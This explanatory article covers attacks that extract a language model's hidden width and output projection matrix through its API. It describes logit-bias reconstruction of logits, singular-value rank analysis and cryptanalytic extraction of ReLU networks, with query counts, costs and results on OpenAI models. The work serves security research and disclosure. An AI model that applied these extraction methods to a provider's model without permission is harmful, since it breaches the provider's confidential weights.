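All the open RMSNorm models that Carlini and colleagues knew of lacked bias terms, so the test might have been detecting biases rather than LayerNorm. To check, they used Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model with a published design but unreleased weights, which combines RMSNorm with biases, including one added to the logits. As expected for an RMSNorm model, its $h$-th singular value did not drop, but they tested no other model of this kind.

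## For which architectures does the method work?

The proof that a model's outputs have a rank equal to its hidden width depends only on the model's last step. Finlayson and colleagues note that any neural network could take the place of the transformer that computes the hidden vector. An outsider can read the width if three conditions hold:

1. The last step is linear, so the network multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix $W$. It may also add a fixed list of numbers, which raises the rank by at most one.
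2. The outsider can see more outputs than the hidden vector has numbers, because the rank can't exceed the number of outputs.
3. Nothing after the linear step destroys the linear relations for good. The softmax passes this test, because it removes only one constant per prompt.

The hidden vectors must also vary in every direction, but that depends more on training than on architecture. The table shows how the conditions apply to six networks.

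| Network | Outputs | Hidden width | What the singular values give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a dense transformer | 128,256 | 4,096 | the width |
| Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts | about 262,000 | 2,816 | the width, after a correction for capped logits |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 1,000 | 512 | the width |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 1,000 | 2,048 | only that the width is at least about 1,000 |
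| ByT5 Small, a byte-level language model | 384 | 1,472 | only that the width is at least about 384 |
| Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes | 10,000 | 280 | 9,981 |

### Language models that meet the conditions

Almost every current language model ends in a linear layer, a design that *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still calls the "Standard LM Head". The number of outputs can also be much larger than the width. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 262,144 outputs and a width of 2,560 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

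The method also works on mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of such a model, a small router picks a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Every expert takes in and returns a vector of length $h$, and the layer adds the results to the vector that it passes on. Two prompts may go through entirely different experts, but both end as a vector of length $h$ that is multiplied by the same matrix $W$. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 26 billion weights that uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. A copy of its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives a single width of 2,816. In tests by Ellis and colleagues, width estimates were closer on average for mixture-of-experts models than for the whole set of models.

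Many models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to look up a vector for each input token and to compute the logits. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports 590,118,912 embedding weights for its smallest model, which is exactly the vocabulary of 256,128 times the width of 2,304, so the model uses one matrix for both. Tying changes the values in $W$ but not its shape, and the rank is still $h$. An outsider who extracted all of $W$ from a tied model would also get the input vectors, in the same unknown coordinates.

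Other recent additions don't change the last step. The smallest Gemma 4 models look up extra vectors for each token in every layer, but these feed into the layers and don't lengthen the final vector. Gemma 4 also comes with small companion models, of width 256 or 1,024, that draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Standard drafting schemes don't change the main model's probabilities, so an API that reports them still exposes the main model's width.

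State-space models replace attention with a running summary of the text, which they update at each token. Hybrid models alternate the two kinds of layer. The proof covers any of these models that ends in a linear output layer, as Mamba, the best-known state-space model, does. Carlini and colleagues tested only transformers, so this conclusion rests on the algebra. The size of the running summary is separate from the hidden width, and the rank doesn't reveal it.

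The rank measures the narrowest linear bottleneck before the outputs, which is usually but not always the hidden width. Godey and Artzi trained models with squeezed output layers, and an outsider would measure 32 for the narrowest of them, whatever the width of the earlier layers. The rank can also be too high if an API serves several models under one name. If a service sent some prompts to a model of width 4,096 and others to one of width 2,048, with a shared vocabulary, the combined table would normally have rank 6,144. Because that is a plausible width, the outsider might not notice the error unless different batches of prompts gave different ranks.

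### Networks with too few outputs

The method can't find the width of ResNet-50, an image classifier that computes 1,000 class scores from a final hidden layer of width 2,048. Its output matrix is 1,000 by 2,048, so its rank is at most 1,000. If the outsider sees probabilities, the limit is 999, because centring removes one dimension. More pictures don't help, because the table of outputs would have the same rank whether the width were 1,000 or 100,000. ResNet-18 has the same 1,000 classes but a width of only 512, so an outsider who sees all its scores could find the width with a few hundred more than 512 pictures.

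Byte-level language models are protected from the method because, like ResNet-50, they have fewer outputs than hidden dimensions. ByT5, which Google published in 2021, reads and writes text as bytes instead of tokens. It has 384 outputs, made up of the 256 possible byte values and some special symbols, while its smallest version has a width of 1,472. Asking the model for several bytes in a row doesn't help, because it computes a new hidden vector for each byte and multiplies it by the same 384-row matrix. Such a model has no softmax bottleneck, since its hidden vector has enough numbers to produce any distribution over the outputs. These models are slower, because they have to run several times to write what a token-based model writes in one step.

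### Mixtures of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes meets the first two conditions but breaks the third, because it averages several sets of probabilities, each computed from its own hidden vector $x_k$. The weights $\pi_k$ of the average also depend on the prompt:

$$p = \sum_k \pi_k \, \text{softmax}(W x_k)$$

A mixture-of-experts model combines its experts' results before multiplying by $W$, so the combination is another hidden vector. This mixture of softmaxes combines results after the softmax instead. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a sum of logarithms, so taking logs no longer recovers a linear function of the hidden vectors. Treating the measured rank as the width would overestimate the width by a factor of about 35.

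The outputs still depend on a limited set of hidden numbers, so they lie on a curved surface with far fewer than 9,981 dimensions. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional but does not fit in a plane. Singular values show only how many linear dimensions are needed to contain the points, not the dimension of the surface. Someone who suspected a mixture might try to fit the curved surface directly, but that is much harder than computing one singular value decomposition.

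### Capped logits

Google's Gemma 2 models also bend their outputs, but in a way that an outsider can reverse. After the multiplication by $W$, the model replaces each logit $z_i$ with

$$z'_i = 30 \tanh(z_i / 30)$$

Gemma 2 replaces each final logit x with 30·tanh(x/30), which always lies between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change, so 5 becomes 4.95, but 20 becomes 17.5 and 60 becomes 28.9. (Gemma 2 also caps scores inside its attention layers, at 50, but this happens before the last step and doesn't affect the rank of the logit matrix.) Configuration files on Hugging Face list the same final cap of 30 for a Gemma 4 model and for a model of width 4,096 built on the Gemma 3 design. Google publishes the weights of these models, so the cap can't be meant for secrecy.

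The four-token toy model shows the effect of the cap when its three hidden vectors are made ten times larger. The logits are then (10, 20, 30, −10), (30, 10, 40, 20) and (20, −10, 10, 30), and without a cap their singular values are 67.1, 38.7 and 0. With the cap, the three lists become (9.6, 17.5, 22.8, −9.6), (22.8, 9.6, 26.1, 17.5) and (17.5, −9.6, 9.6, 22.8). The third is no longer the second minus the first, and the singular values are 51.0, 31.8 and 3.9. The largest-gap rule still returns 2 because the biggest drop comes after the second value, but that drop is now only a factor of eight.

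For moderate logits the cap is close to $z' = z - z^3/2700$, and the cubed term interferes with the method. A logit is a weighted sum of $h$ hidden numbers, so its cube is a weighted sum of products of three hidden numbers. A model of width 2,304 has about two billion distinct products of this kind, far more than its 256,128 outputs, so the cubed term can add variation in every output direction. If most logits are small, the added variation is small and the drop at $h$ may still be visible. But in a real model, the outputs often vary little along the last few directions that come from the hidden layer, and the cubed term could hide them.

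There is some evidence that the bend is large in ordinary use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines experiments that alter a model's hidden vectors, and tests a formula that treats the readout as nearly linear. The formula's predictions were off by a median of 2.1 to 5.6 percent in models without a cap, and by 28 percent in Gemma 2. Running Gemma 2 with the same weights but without the cap showed that the cap accounts for most, but not all, of this difference.

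An outsider who has the capped logits can undo the cap exactly, apart from rounding, because tanh is one-to-one. Applying $z_i = 30\,\text{artanh}(z'_i/30)$ restores each logit, and the ordinary method then works. Log-probabilities make this harder, because each is a capped logit minus an unknown constant $c$. Centring removes the constant for uncapped models, but with a cap the outsider needs to know $c$ for each prompt, since artanh turns a constant shift into one that varies between logits.

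The cap narrows down $c$. Every capped logit lies between −30 and 30, so if the highest and lowest log-probabilities for a prompt are 45 apart, the constant can only vary over a range of 15. Within that range, the outsider can search for the constants that give the restored table a low rank. There is enough data to determine them. For a model of width 2,304, a table of 3,000 prompts and 3,000 tokens contains nine million numbers, while a table of rank 2,304 and the 3,000 constants together have about 8.5 million free parameters, plus one more if the size of the cap is unknown. The search is harder than a plain singular value decomposition, and none of the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested had a cap, so their accuracy figures don't apply here.

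Rounding also matters more for capped logits. If the software stores them in bfloat16, the neighbouring values 24 and 24.125 correspond to raw logits of about 33.0 and 33.3, so the rounding error is nearly three times as large after the correction. Raw logits above about 103 would all round to 30, and artanh can't recover them. The outsider can leave out tokens with very high logits.

### Counting neurons in small ReLU networks

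A classifier for handwritten digits might have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and ten outputs, one per digit. Its outputs have rank at most 10, so their rank can't reveal the width of 64 the way it can for a language model. Cryptographers can still recover both widths by starting from the input. Their attacks work on fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

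Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 3)$$

Its graph is flat up to $x = 1$, where the first neuron switches on and the slope becomes 1. At $x = 3$ the second neuron switches on and the slope becomes 3. The graph has two kinks, one for each neuron. An attacker can find them from outputs alone by computing $\big(f(x+\epsilon) + f(x-\epsilon) - 2f(x)\big)/\epsilon$ for a small step $\epsilon$. The result is zero where the graph is straight and equals the change in slope at a kink. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is 1 at the first kink and 2 at the second.

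If the network has many inputs, the kinks also reveal the weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) sets out the usual three steps:

1. Find critical points, which are inputs where some neuron is just switching on or off.
2. Recover the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to a common scale. For a neuron that computes $3a - 2b$ from inputs $a$ and $b$, the change in slope is proportional to 3 along $a$, to 2 along $b$, and to 1 along both together. The last figure shows that the two weights have opposite signs.
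3. Recover the overall sign, because a neuron that computes $2b - 3a$ has its kinks in exactly the same places.

The attacker then works out what the first layer does to any input, treats its output as the new input, and repeats the steps for the next layer. The kinks help to separate the layers. When a network has many inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary, while a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 that this pattern reveals information about a network's architecture. In the same year Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned the layer-by-layer approach into an attack on networks of any depth, and in 2023 Shamir and colleagues published a version whose running time grows only polynomially with the network's size.

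Most of these attacks recovered the weights but assumed the widths were known. For example, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's method groups the critical points by neuron and keeps as many of the largest groups as the layer has neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption by guessing a width of 1, then 2, and so on, and checking each guess. In one check, if the guess is three too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros, because three of the supposed neurons don't exist. Another check takes a neuron at its switching point and changes the input to push only that neuron to its "off" side. The output should stay the same, since the neuron contributes 0 either way. If the attacker has missed some neurons in the layer, the push affects them too and the output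 changes.

Both checks gave the right widths for every network Shen and colleagues tried them on. The largest was a digit classifier like the one above, with 784 inputs and about 55,000 weights. The faster check needed about 8 million queries and 44 minutes, and the slower one about 14 million queries and two and a half hours. In three of the smaller tests of the slower check, the researchers supplied the correct signs to keep sign errors out of the comparison.

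The attacks need continuous inputs because the attacker has to approach a kink in tiny steps. They need precise outputs because each measurement subtracts nearly equal numbers. In the two-neuron network, a step of 0.001 around $x = 3$ gives outputs of 1.999, 2 and 2.003. In bfloat16 all three round to 2, and the kink disappears. A larger step would still reveal the kink after rounding, but in a network with thousands of neurons it might jump over several kinks at once. Shen and colleagues relied on high-precision outputs. In one of their tests, the error of a fit fell to about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when the guessed width was correct, which is too small to detect with 32-bit outputs.

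Other recent work relaxes the precision requirement. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use all of a network's outputs instead of one. When a neuron switches on, the slopes of all the outputs change by a rank-one matrix, which is the outer product of the neuron's incoming weights and its effect on each output. They found that using this structure improves the estimates at 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision.

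Some attacks use only the label of the highest-scoring class, without the scores themselves. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports copies of networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons that agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of random inputs. Collecting the necessary critical points still took many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) focuses on that difficulty and questions whether such attacks remain practical as networks grow.

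None of this carries over to a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues point out that these models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't look for a kink at a point halfway between "stove" and "table". Most language models also use smooth activations, which have no kinks, instead of ReLU, and they contain attention and normalisation layers that the attacks can't handle. Their APIs return outputs of limited precision, and the models are orders of magnitude larger than any network these attacks have recovered. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has roughly 145,000 times as many weights as Shen and colleagues' digit classifier.

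## How are full outputs rebuilt when an API shows only a few probabilities?

Reading the width from singular values takes thousands of logits for each of thousands of prompts, but OpenAI's API in early 2024 showed only five log-probabilities at a time. The logit-bias attack gets around this limit by repeating each prompt, raising the logits of a few different tokens each time, and calculating their unbiased logits from the returned log-probabilities.

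Suppose the API returns only the top two log-probabilities for the toy vocabulary of "stove", "table" and "moon", whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. Without a bias, the user sees −0.41 for "stove", −1.41 for "table" and nothing for "moon". A bias of 5 on "moon" raises its logit to 5, and the API now returns −0.07 for "moon" and −3.07 for "stove". If these numbers were logits, the user could subtract the bias to recover the original value. But they are log-probabilities, and subtracting 5 from −0.07 gives −5.07, while the true log-probability of "moon" is −2.41. The subtraction fails because the bias also enlarges the sum in the softmax denominator, raising its logarithm from 2.41 to 5.07, and the API doesn't report that logarithm.

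### Comparing each token with a reference token

The difference between two log-probabilities in the same answer doesn't depend on the softmax sum. Let $R$ be the likeliest token without any bias, and let $i$ be a token that the user raises by $B$. If $c$ is the logarithm of the new softmax sum, the API returns

$$y_R = z_R - c \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_i = z_i + B - c$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

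$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the toy example, −3.07 + 0.07 + 5 is 2, which is the true gap between "stove" and "moon". (The formula printed in Carlini and colleagues' paper has a minus sign in front of $B$. Their own definition of $y_i$ leads to a plus, and so does an equivalent formula from Finlayson and colleagues.)

With five visible tokens, the user can raise four at once. The reference token stays in view because no unbiased token has a higher logit, so only the four raised tokens can overtake it. Each query raises four new tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. In general, an API that shows $k$ log-probabilities gives $k-1$ logits per query. The bias must be large enough to lift the chosen tokens into the top five. Carlini and colleagues report that, for most models and the prompts they used, every token's logit was within 100 of the top one.

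The result is a list of logits relative to the reference token, whose own logit the user can set to 0. The reference token usually differs between prompts, which adds a different constant to each prompt's list, but centring each list removes these constants. Recovering the actual log-probabilities requires one more query per prompt, without a bias, to read the reference token's log-probability.

### Measuring several prompts with one query

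Most APIs charge by the token and limit the number of queries per minute, so both token and query counts matter. The shortest possible query has one input token and one output token, or half a token for each of the four logits. In practice, gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query, which raised the total to 2.25 tokens per logit.

OpenAI's API used to return log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's, so one long prompt would have given a set of outputs after each of its tokens. OpenAI removed this option in 2023, but Carlini and colleagues found a way to get nearly the same effect from the answer. They give some token $x$ a large bias $B$ and the four tokens they want to measure a smaller bias $B'$. If the two biases are far enough apart, the model always writes $x$, and if $B'$ is large enough, the other four tokens still make the top five. The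 model therefore answers "x x x x …", and the API returns log-probabilities for the same five tokens at every step.

Each step is in effect a new prompt, because the model reads the original text followed by one more $x$. The token $x$ serves as the reference, with $B' - B$ in place of $B$ in the formula. A 20-token answer gives 80 logits for 28 tokens, including the overhead, or 0.35 tokens per logit, and cuts the number of queries by a factor of 20. Starting from many different texts probably still helps, because the hidden vectors after long runs of the same token might resemble one another, which would make the faintest directions harder to detect.

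### Why the faster variant is less reliable

The reference token takes up one of the five tokens shown in every API response. A user can do without it because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one.

Raising one token by $B$ multiplies its term in the softmax sum by $e^B$ and leaves all the other terms alone. Its odds, $p/(1-p)$, therefore grow by exactly $e^B$. In the toy example, "moon" had a probability of 93.6 percent after a bias of 5, which is odds of 14.7. Dividing by $e^5$, or 148.4, gives odds of 0.099 and a probability of 9 percent, the right answer. The user needed no log-probability except that of "moon" itself. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, starts from this case, with one call for each token in the vocabulary, and then generalises it. If the user raises $k$ tokens together and their biased probabilities $p'_j$ add up to $S$, the same argument applied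 to the whole group gives

$$p_i = \frac{p'_i}{e^B(1-S) + S}$$

All five places now yield a logit, so the cost should fall from a quarter of a query per logit to a fifth.

The term $1-S$ is vulnerable to rounding error. If the bias on "moon" were 20, the logarithm of the softmax sum would be 20.00000002. To get the log-probability, the software subtracts this from the logit of 20, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both numbers to the same value, so the API returns 0. It would also return 0 if the original logit of "moon" had been 1 or −1, so the original logit can't be recovered from the output. With a bias of 100, even 64-bit arithmetic would fail. The reference-token formula avoids this problem because it uses the difference between −18 and 0, which rounding hardly affects.

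A smaller bias keeps more of the information but may not bring the token into the API's visible results, and the best bias differs from token to token. Carlini and colleagues mention two ways to choose it. Justin Chiu's openlogprobs package starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared. Hayase and colleagues, who already had a rough estimate of each logit, chose the bias that would cancel it. Carlini and colleagues' own implementation had to repeat queries with adjusted biases and needed 0.64 queries per logit, more than twice as many as the method with a reference token, and its results were less precise.

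### With only one log-probability in view

A provider could restrict the API much further, showing only the top token's log-probability and accepting only two biases, 0 and −1. An attacker can then no longer raise a hidden token to the top. Carlini and colleagues showed that the logits still leak, because lowering a hidden token $t$ leaves slightly more probability for the other tokens, and how much the top token gains depends on how likely $t$ was.

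Let $N$ be the softmax sum without a bias and $p$ the probability of $t$. A bias of −1 divides the term for $t$, which is $pN$, by $e$, so the new sum is $N(1 + (1/e - 1)p)$. The top token's logit is the same in both queries, so its log-probability changes only through the sum:

$$y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}} = \log\big(1 + (1/e - 1)p\big)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\exp(y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}) - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

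In the toy example, a bias of −1 on "moon" raises the log-probability of "stove" from −0.4076 to −0.3490. The old value minus the new one is −0.0586, and subtracting one from its exponential gives −0.0569. Dividing that by e⁻¹ − 1 = −0.6321 gives 0.09, the probability of "moon" without the bias. The logarithm of this probability is the logit of "moon" minus a constant that is the same for every token after that prompt. After one query without a bias, each further query gives one logit, up to this constant.

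The method is less accurate for unlikely tokens, which make up nearly all of a vocabulary. Lowering a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top token's log-probability by about 0.0000006. If that log-probability is near −0.41, 32-bit arithmetic can store it only in steps of about 0.00000003, so the estimate may be off by several percent. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, rounding erases the change.

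*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had described a related method a few months earlier. It also compares the top token's log-probability with and without a bias, but the bias is positive and large enough to make the hidden token the most likely. This makes the change much easier to measure. With a bias of 5 on "moon", the log-probability of "stove" falls by 2.66, instead of rising by 0.06 as it does with a negative bias. However, "stove" drops to second place, so the API has to show two log-probabilities.

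All these variants solve equations of the same type. If a query with biases $b_j$ returns the log-probability $a$ for token $i$, the definition of the softmax gives

$$\sum_j e^{b_j} e^{z_j} = e^{b_i - a}\, e^{z_i}$$

The user knows the biases and $a$, so this is a linear equation in the unknown numbers $e^{z_j}$. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who can't choose the biases freely, or can't control which tokens come back, could collect one equation fewer than there are tokens. They could then fix one logit at 0 and solve for the others. More answers would help average out errors.

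### With no log-probabilities at all

Some APIs let users add a bias to a token's logit but return only text. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose that token is "stove", and its logit is 2 higher than that of "moon". If the user raises "moon" by less than 2, the answer is still "stove", and if by more than 2, it is "moon". The smallest bias that changes the answer is therefore the gap between the two logits, and the user can find it by binary search. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, the user tries 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, and gets "moon" each time. A bias of 1.56 gives "stove", 2.34 gives "moon" and 1.95 gives "stove". After these eight queries, the user knows the gap is between 1.95 and 2.34.

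Morris and colleagues also published this method. They wanted to reconstruct hidden prompts, the text a provider places before the user's message, and did not look at the width. They tested it on a copy of Llama 2 behind a simulated API that accepted a bias and returned only the top token. Binary search recovered useful probabilities in fewer queries than repeated random sampling, which almost never produces very unlikely words.

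Each query halves the range, so reaching a precision of $\varepsilon$ from a range of $B$ takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ queries per token. For a range of 100 and a precision of one millionth, that is about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. (Finlayson and colleagues' cost table gives 800,000, which is the result with a base-10 logarithm.) If the API also reports the top token's log-probability, subtracting the gap from it gives the hidden token's log-probability, as Nazir and colleagues describe. Finding the width doesn't require this step.

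Searching for one token at a time is inefficient because each query gives only a yes or a no. If the user raises 300 tokens at once, the most that OpenAI allowed, and token $k$ comes back, then $z_k + b_k$ is at least as large as $z_j + b_j$ for every other token $j$, so a single query gives hundreds of inequalities. Carlini and colleagues keep a lower and an upper limit for each logit and tighten them after every query. Finding the tightest limits that fit all the inequalities is equivalent to finding shortest paths in a network, which a computer can do for 300 tokens in about the time the API takes to reply.

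The number of queries needed depends heavily on the choice of biases. Carlini and colleagues first chose each bias so that the token would tie with the top token if its logit were at the midpoint of its current range. The API then returned tokens with wide ranges much more often than the others, and a predictable answer gives little information. Their improved version sets the biases so that each of the 300 tokens beats the top token only if its logit is in roughly the highest 2 percent of its range. If logits are equally likely to be anywhere in their ranges, the API returns the top token about 1 time in 301, as it would if all 301 tokens were equally likely. This change reduced the queries needed per logit from 5.4 to 3.7 and improved the precision.

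Carlini and colleagues also worked out how much better any method of this kind could be. Finding a logit to within $\varepsilon$, in a range of length $B$, takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ bits of information. An answer that is always one of about $N$ tokens carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. No method can therefore use fewer queries per logit than

$$\frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 N}$$

For $B = 100$ and $N = 300$, this comes to about 1.5 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision, 3.0 for 18 bits and 3.6 for 23 bits. The improved search reached 18 bits with 3.7 queries per logit, which left little room for improvement.

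The bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues think a distribution with most logits bunched together would be more realistic, which would lower the bound. Real logits are not independent either, because they lie in the model's $h$-dimensional output subspace. Finlayson and colleagues use this to rebuild later outputs with fewer queries. Once the subspace is known, about $h$ logits from a new prompt determine all the others. For a width of 4,096 and five logits per query, they estimate that rebuilding an output takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000. This method can't reduce the number of queries needed to find the width, because the user has to know the subspace already.

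### When the API gives several answers to one query

The reconstruction described so far assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, but Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API didn't always behave this way. They suggest that the provider may run copies of a model on different hardware, each with slightly different rounding, and that any copy might answer a given query. The attack assembles each list of logits from thousands of separate answers. If these come from different copies, the list mixes slightly different hidden vectors and no longer lies exactly in the output subspace.

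When slightly different copies of a model may answer different queries, one solution is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biases on other tokens change the softmax sum but not the difference between these two log-probabilities, so the difference identifies the copy that answered. For example, if the log-probabilities of "stove" and "table" are 1.00 apart in one copy and 1.02 apart in another, the user can sort the answers into two groups, whichever tokens each query raised, and continue until one group covers every token.

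This leaves three logits per query instead of four. If there are $n$ copies and each is equally likely to answer, the user has to send each query $n$ times on average before a particular copy responds. With $k$ visible log-probabilities, a full output over a vocabulary of $v$ tokens takes about $nv/(k-2)$ calls, or about 133,000 for four copies, 100,000 tokens and $k=5$. The method works only if there are few copies and each one answers consistently. If the API added fresh random noise to every answer, the difference would not be limited to a few recognisable values.

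### Precision, and the budget for the width alone

Carlini and colleagues measured each variant's precision as the average number of bits on which the recovered logits agree with the known true values. Ten bits correspond to about three decimal digits. The last column of the table applies their query counts to a model of width 4,096.

| Variant | Log-probabilities shown | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries to find a width of 4,096 |
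|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 4.4 million |
| No reference token | top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 11 million |
| Bias of −1 | top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 18 million |
| Binary search, one token at a time | none | 7.2 | 10.0 | 176 million |
| Search on many tokens, first version | none | 15.7 | 5.4 | 95 million |
| Search on many tokens, improved | none | 18.0 | 3.7 | 65 million |

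The last column assumes a table of 4,200 prompts by 4,200 tokens, or 17.64 million logits. At four logits per query, the reference-token method needs 4.41 million queries. Measuring all 128,256 tokens of a vocabulary like Llama 3.1 8B's for each prompt would take about 135 million. Using 1,000 more prompts and 1,000 more tokens than the width would make the last few directions easier to see, but would raise the reference-token method's total to about 6.5 million queries.

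At ten queries a second, 4.41 million queries would take about five days. Getting 20 output tokens from each query would reduce this to about 220,000 queries and six hours. If the API switched at random between four copies of the model, the fix with two unbiased tokens would need about 23.5 million ordinary queries.

Precision matters as well as the number of queries, because errors in the recovered logits make the drop in the singular values harder to see, just as rounding does. At 23 bits of precision, the errors are about as small as those of 32-bit arithmetic. At 6 or 7 bits, they are larger than the rounding errors of the 16-bit models whose widths Carlini and colleagues measured from complete outputs. An outsider could compensate by repeating queries or collecting a larger table, but either would cost more. On OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues used only the reference-token method,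 with several output tokens per query, because the other variants would have cost much more.

A table of 4,200 by 4,200 would be too small for a model of width 8,192. If the provider had not changed the model in the meantime, the outsider could keep the existing results, measure more tokens for the old prompts, and add new prompts. Because the table has to grow in both directions, the number of queries rises with the square of the width. With the reference-token method, a model of width 1,024 needs about 300,000 queries, and one of width 8,192 needs about 17 million.

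## What did the method find on OpenAI's models?

Two groups measured the hidden widths of OpenAI models in the months before March 2024, when customers could still combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the five widths they found. Finlayson and colleagues studied one model, had no confirmation, and published an estimate about 500 below the width they measured.

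### Five confirmed widths

Carlini and colleagues tested five of the models on sale on 1 January 2024, because these were the only production models for which they could get advance permission. They rebuilt the logits with the reference-token method described in the previous section, then looked for the drop in the singular values.

| Model | Width | Queries, fewer than | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole output projection matrix |
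|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. This was a better test than the earlier ones on open models because nobody outside the company could look up the answers, although one of the paper's fourteen authors worked at OpenAI. The results also showed that logits rebuilt from thousands of separate API answers were precise enough for the method to work, even on a model in commercial use.

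The widths of ada and babbage were the least surprising. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper lists a model with 350 million weights and a width of 1,024, and EleutherAI had already used ada's test scores to match it to a model of that size. The width of babbage-002 was harder to guess because OpenAI had named it as babbage's successor but made it a quarter narrower.

Finding all five widths cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The limit on queries is 20 times higher for these models than for ada, but the cost is 200 to 800 times higher, so most of the difference probably comes from the price per token. Readers can't infer the withheld widths from the query limits, because 40 million queries at four logits each would fill a table of about 12,600 prompts by 12,600 tokens, which is enough for almost any plausible width.

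Getting the whole output projection matrix costs more because it requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues did this for ada and babbage. They compared the result with the true weights, after allowing for the unknown change of coordinates, and found typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models. They didn't extract the matrices of the other three models, to keep those weights secure, and only estimated the cost. (One sentence in their paper describes the full extraction as working on all five models, but their table of results marks it as not implemented for these three.)

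OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold only the gpt-3.5-turbo widths, because it had deprecated the other three models (marked them for withdrawal). At least one of those, babbage-002, stayed available for some time, since a later paper by Finlayson and colleagues used OpenAI's September 2025 price for it.

### 4,096 or 4,608?

Finlayson and colleagues measured a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo, 0125. (OpenAI labels versions by date, so 1106 is from November 2023 and 0125 is from January 2024.) Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs using their variant of the attack for APIs that give varying answers. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

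They took this as an upper limit and guessed that the true width was 4,096, the nearest power of two below the drop, because developers traditionally set widths to powers of two. Faulty outputs can only raise the estimate, so 504 of them would be enough to make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600.

The algebra is right, but it shows only that the measurement could be too high. The 504 is hypothetical, chosen to fill the gap between the two numbers. It would mean that about one output in twelve was faulty and that nearly every faulty output pointed in a new direction. An API that gives varying answers could plausibly produce some faults. However, Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's API on two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at about the same time, and got the exact width for both.

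Developers also follow the custom of using powers of two less consistently than the argument requires, especially at OpenAI. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 for the four GPT-2 models and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3 model. Only 1,024 is a power of two, and the confirmed width of babbage-002, 1,536, isn't one either. However, Ellis and colleagues note that the widths of deployed models are almost always multiples of powers of two, and they round their own estimates to the nearest multiple of 128. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608.

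*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a width of 4,608 on the basis of hardware. A graphics processor multiplies large matrices by cutting the work into tiles and sharing them among its processing units. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip at the time, has 108 of these units. Both 108 and 4,608 are divisible by 9, which would make it easier to share the work evenly. The post puts the chance that 4,608 is the true width at "around even odds". The hardware argument is only suggestive, since 108 doesn't divide 4,608 exactly and many models of width 4,096 run on the same chips. But Google DeepMind did use a width of 4,608 for its largest Gemma 2 model, which came out a few months later.

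The measurement could in principle be too low instead, because a model may use some of its directions too faintly for the method to detect, as GPT-2 Small did. A width of 5,120 would fit the data if about a tenth of the model's directions were undetectable. That is a much larger share than the 1.4 percent the method missed in GPT-2 Small, and it missed almost none in the other open models tested.

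| Candidate width | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | At least 504 of nearly 6,000 outputs added a false direction |
| 4,608 | At most 42 outputs did |
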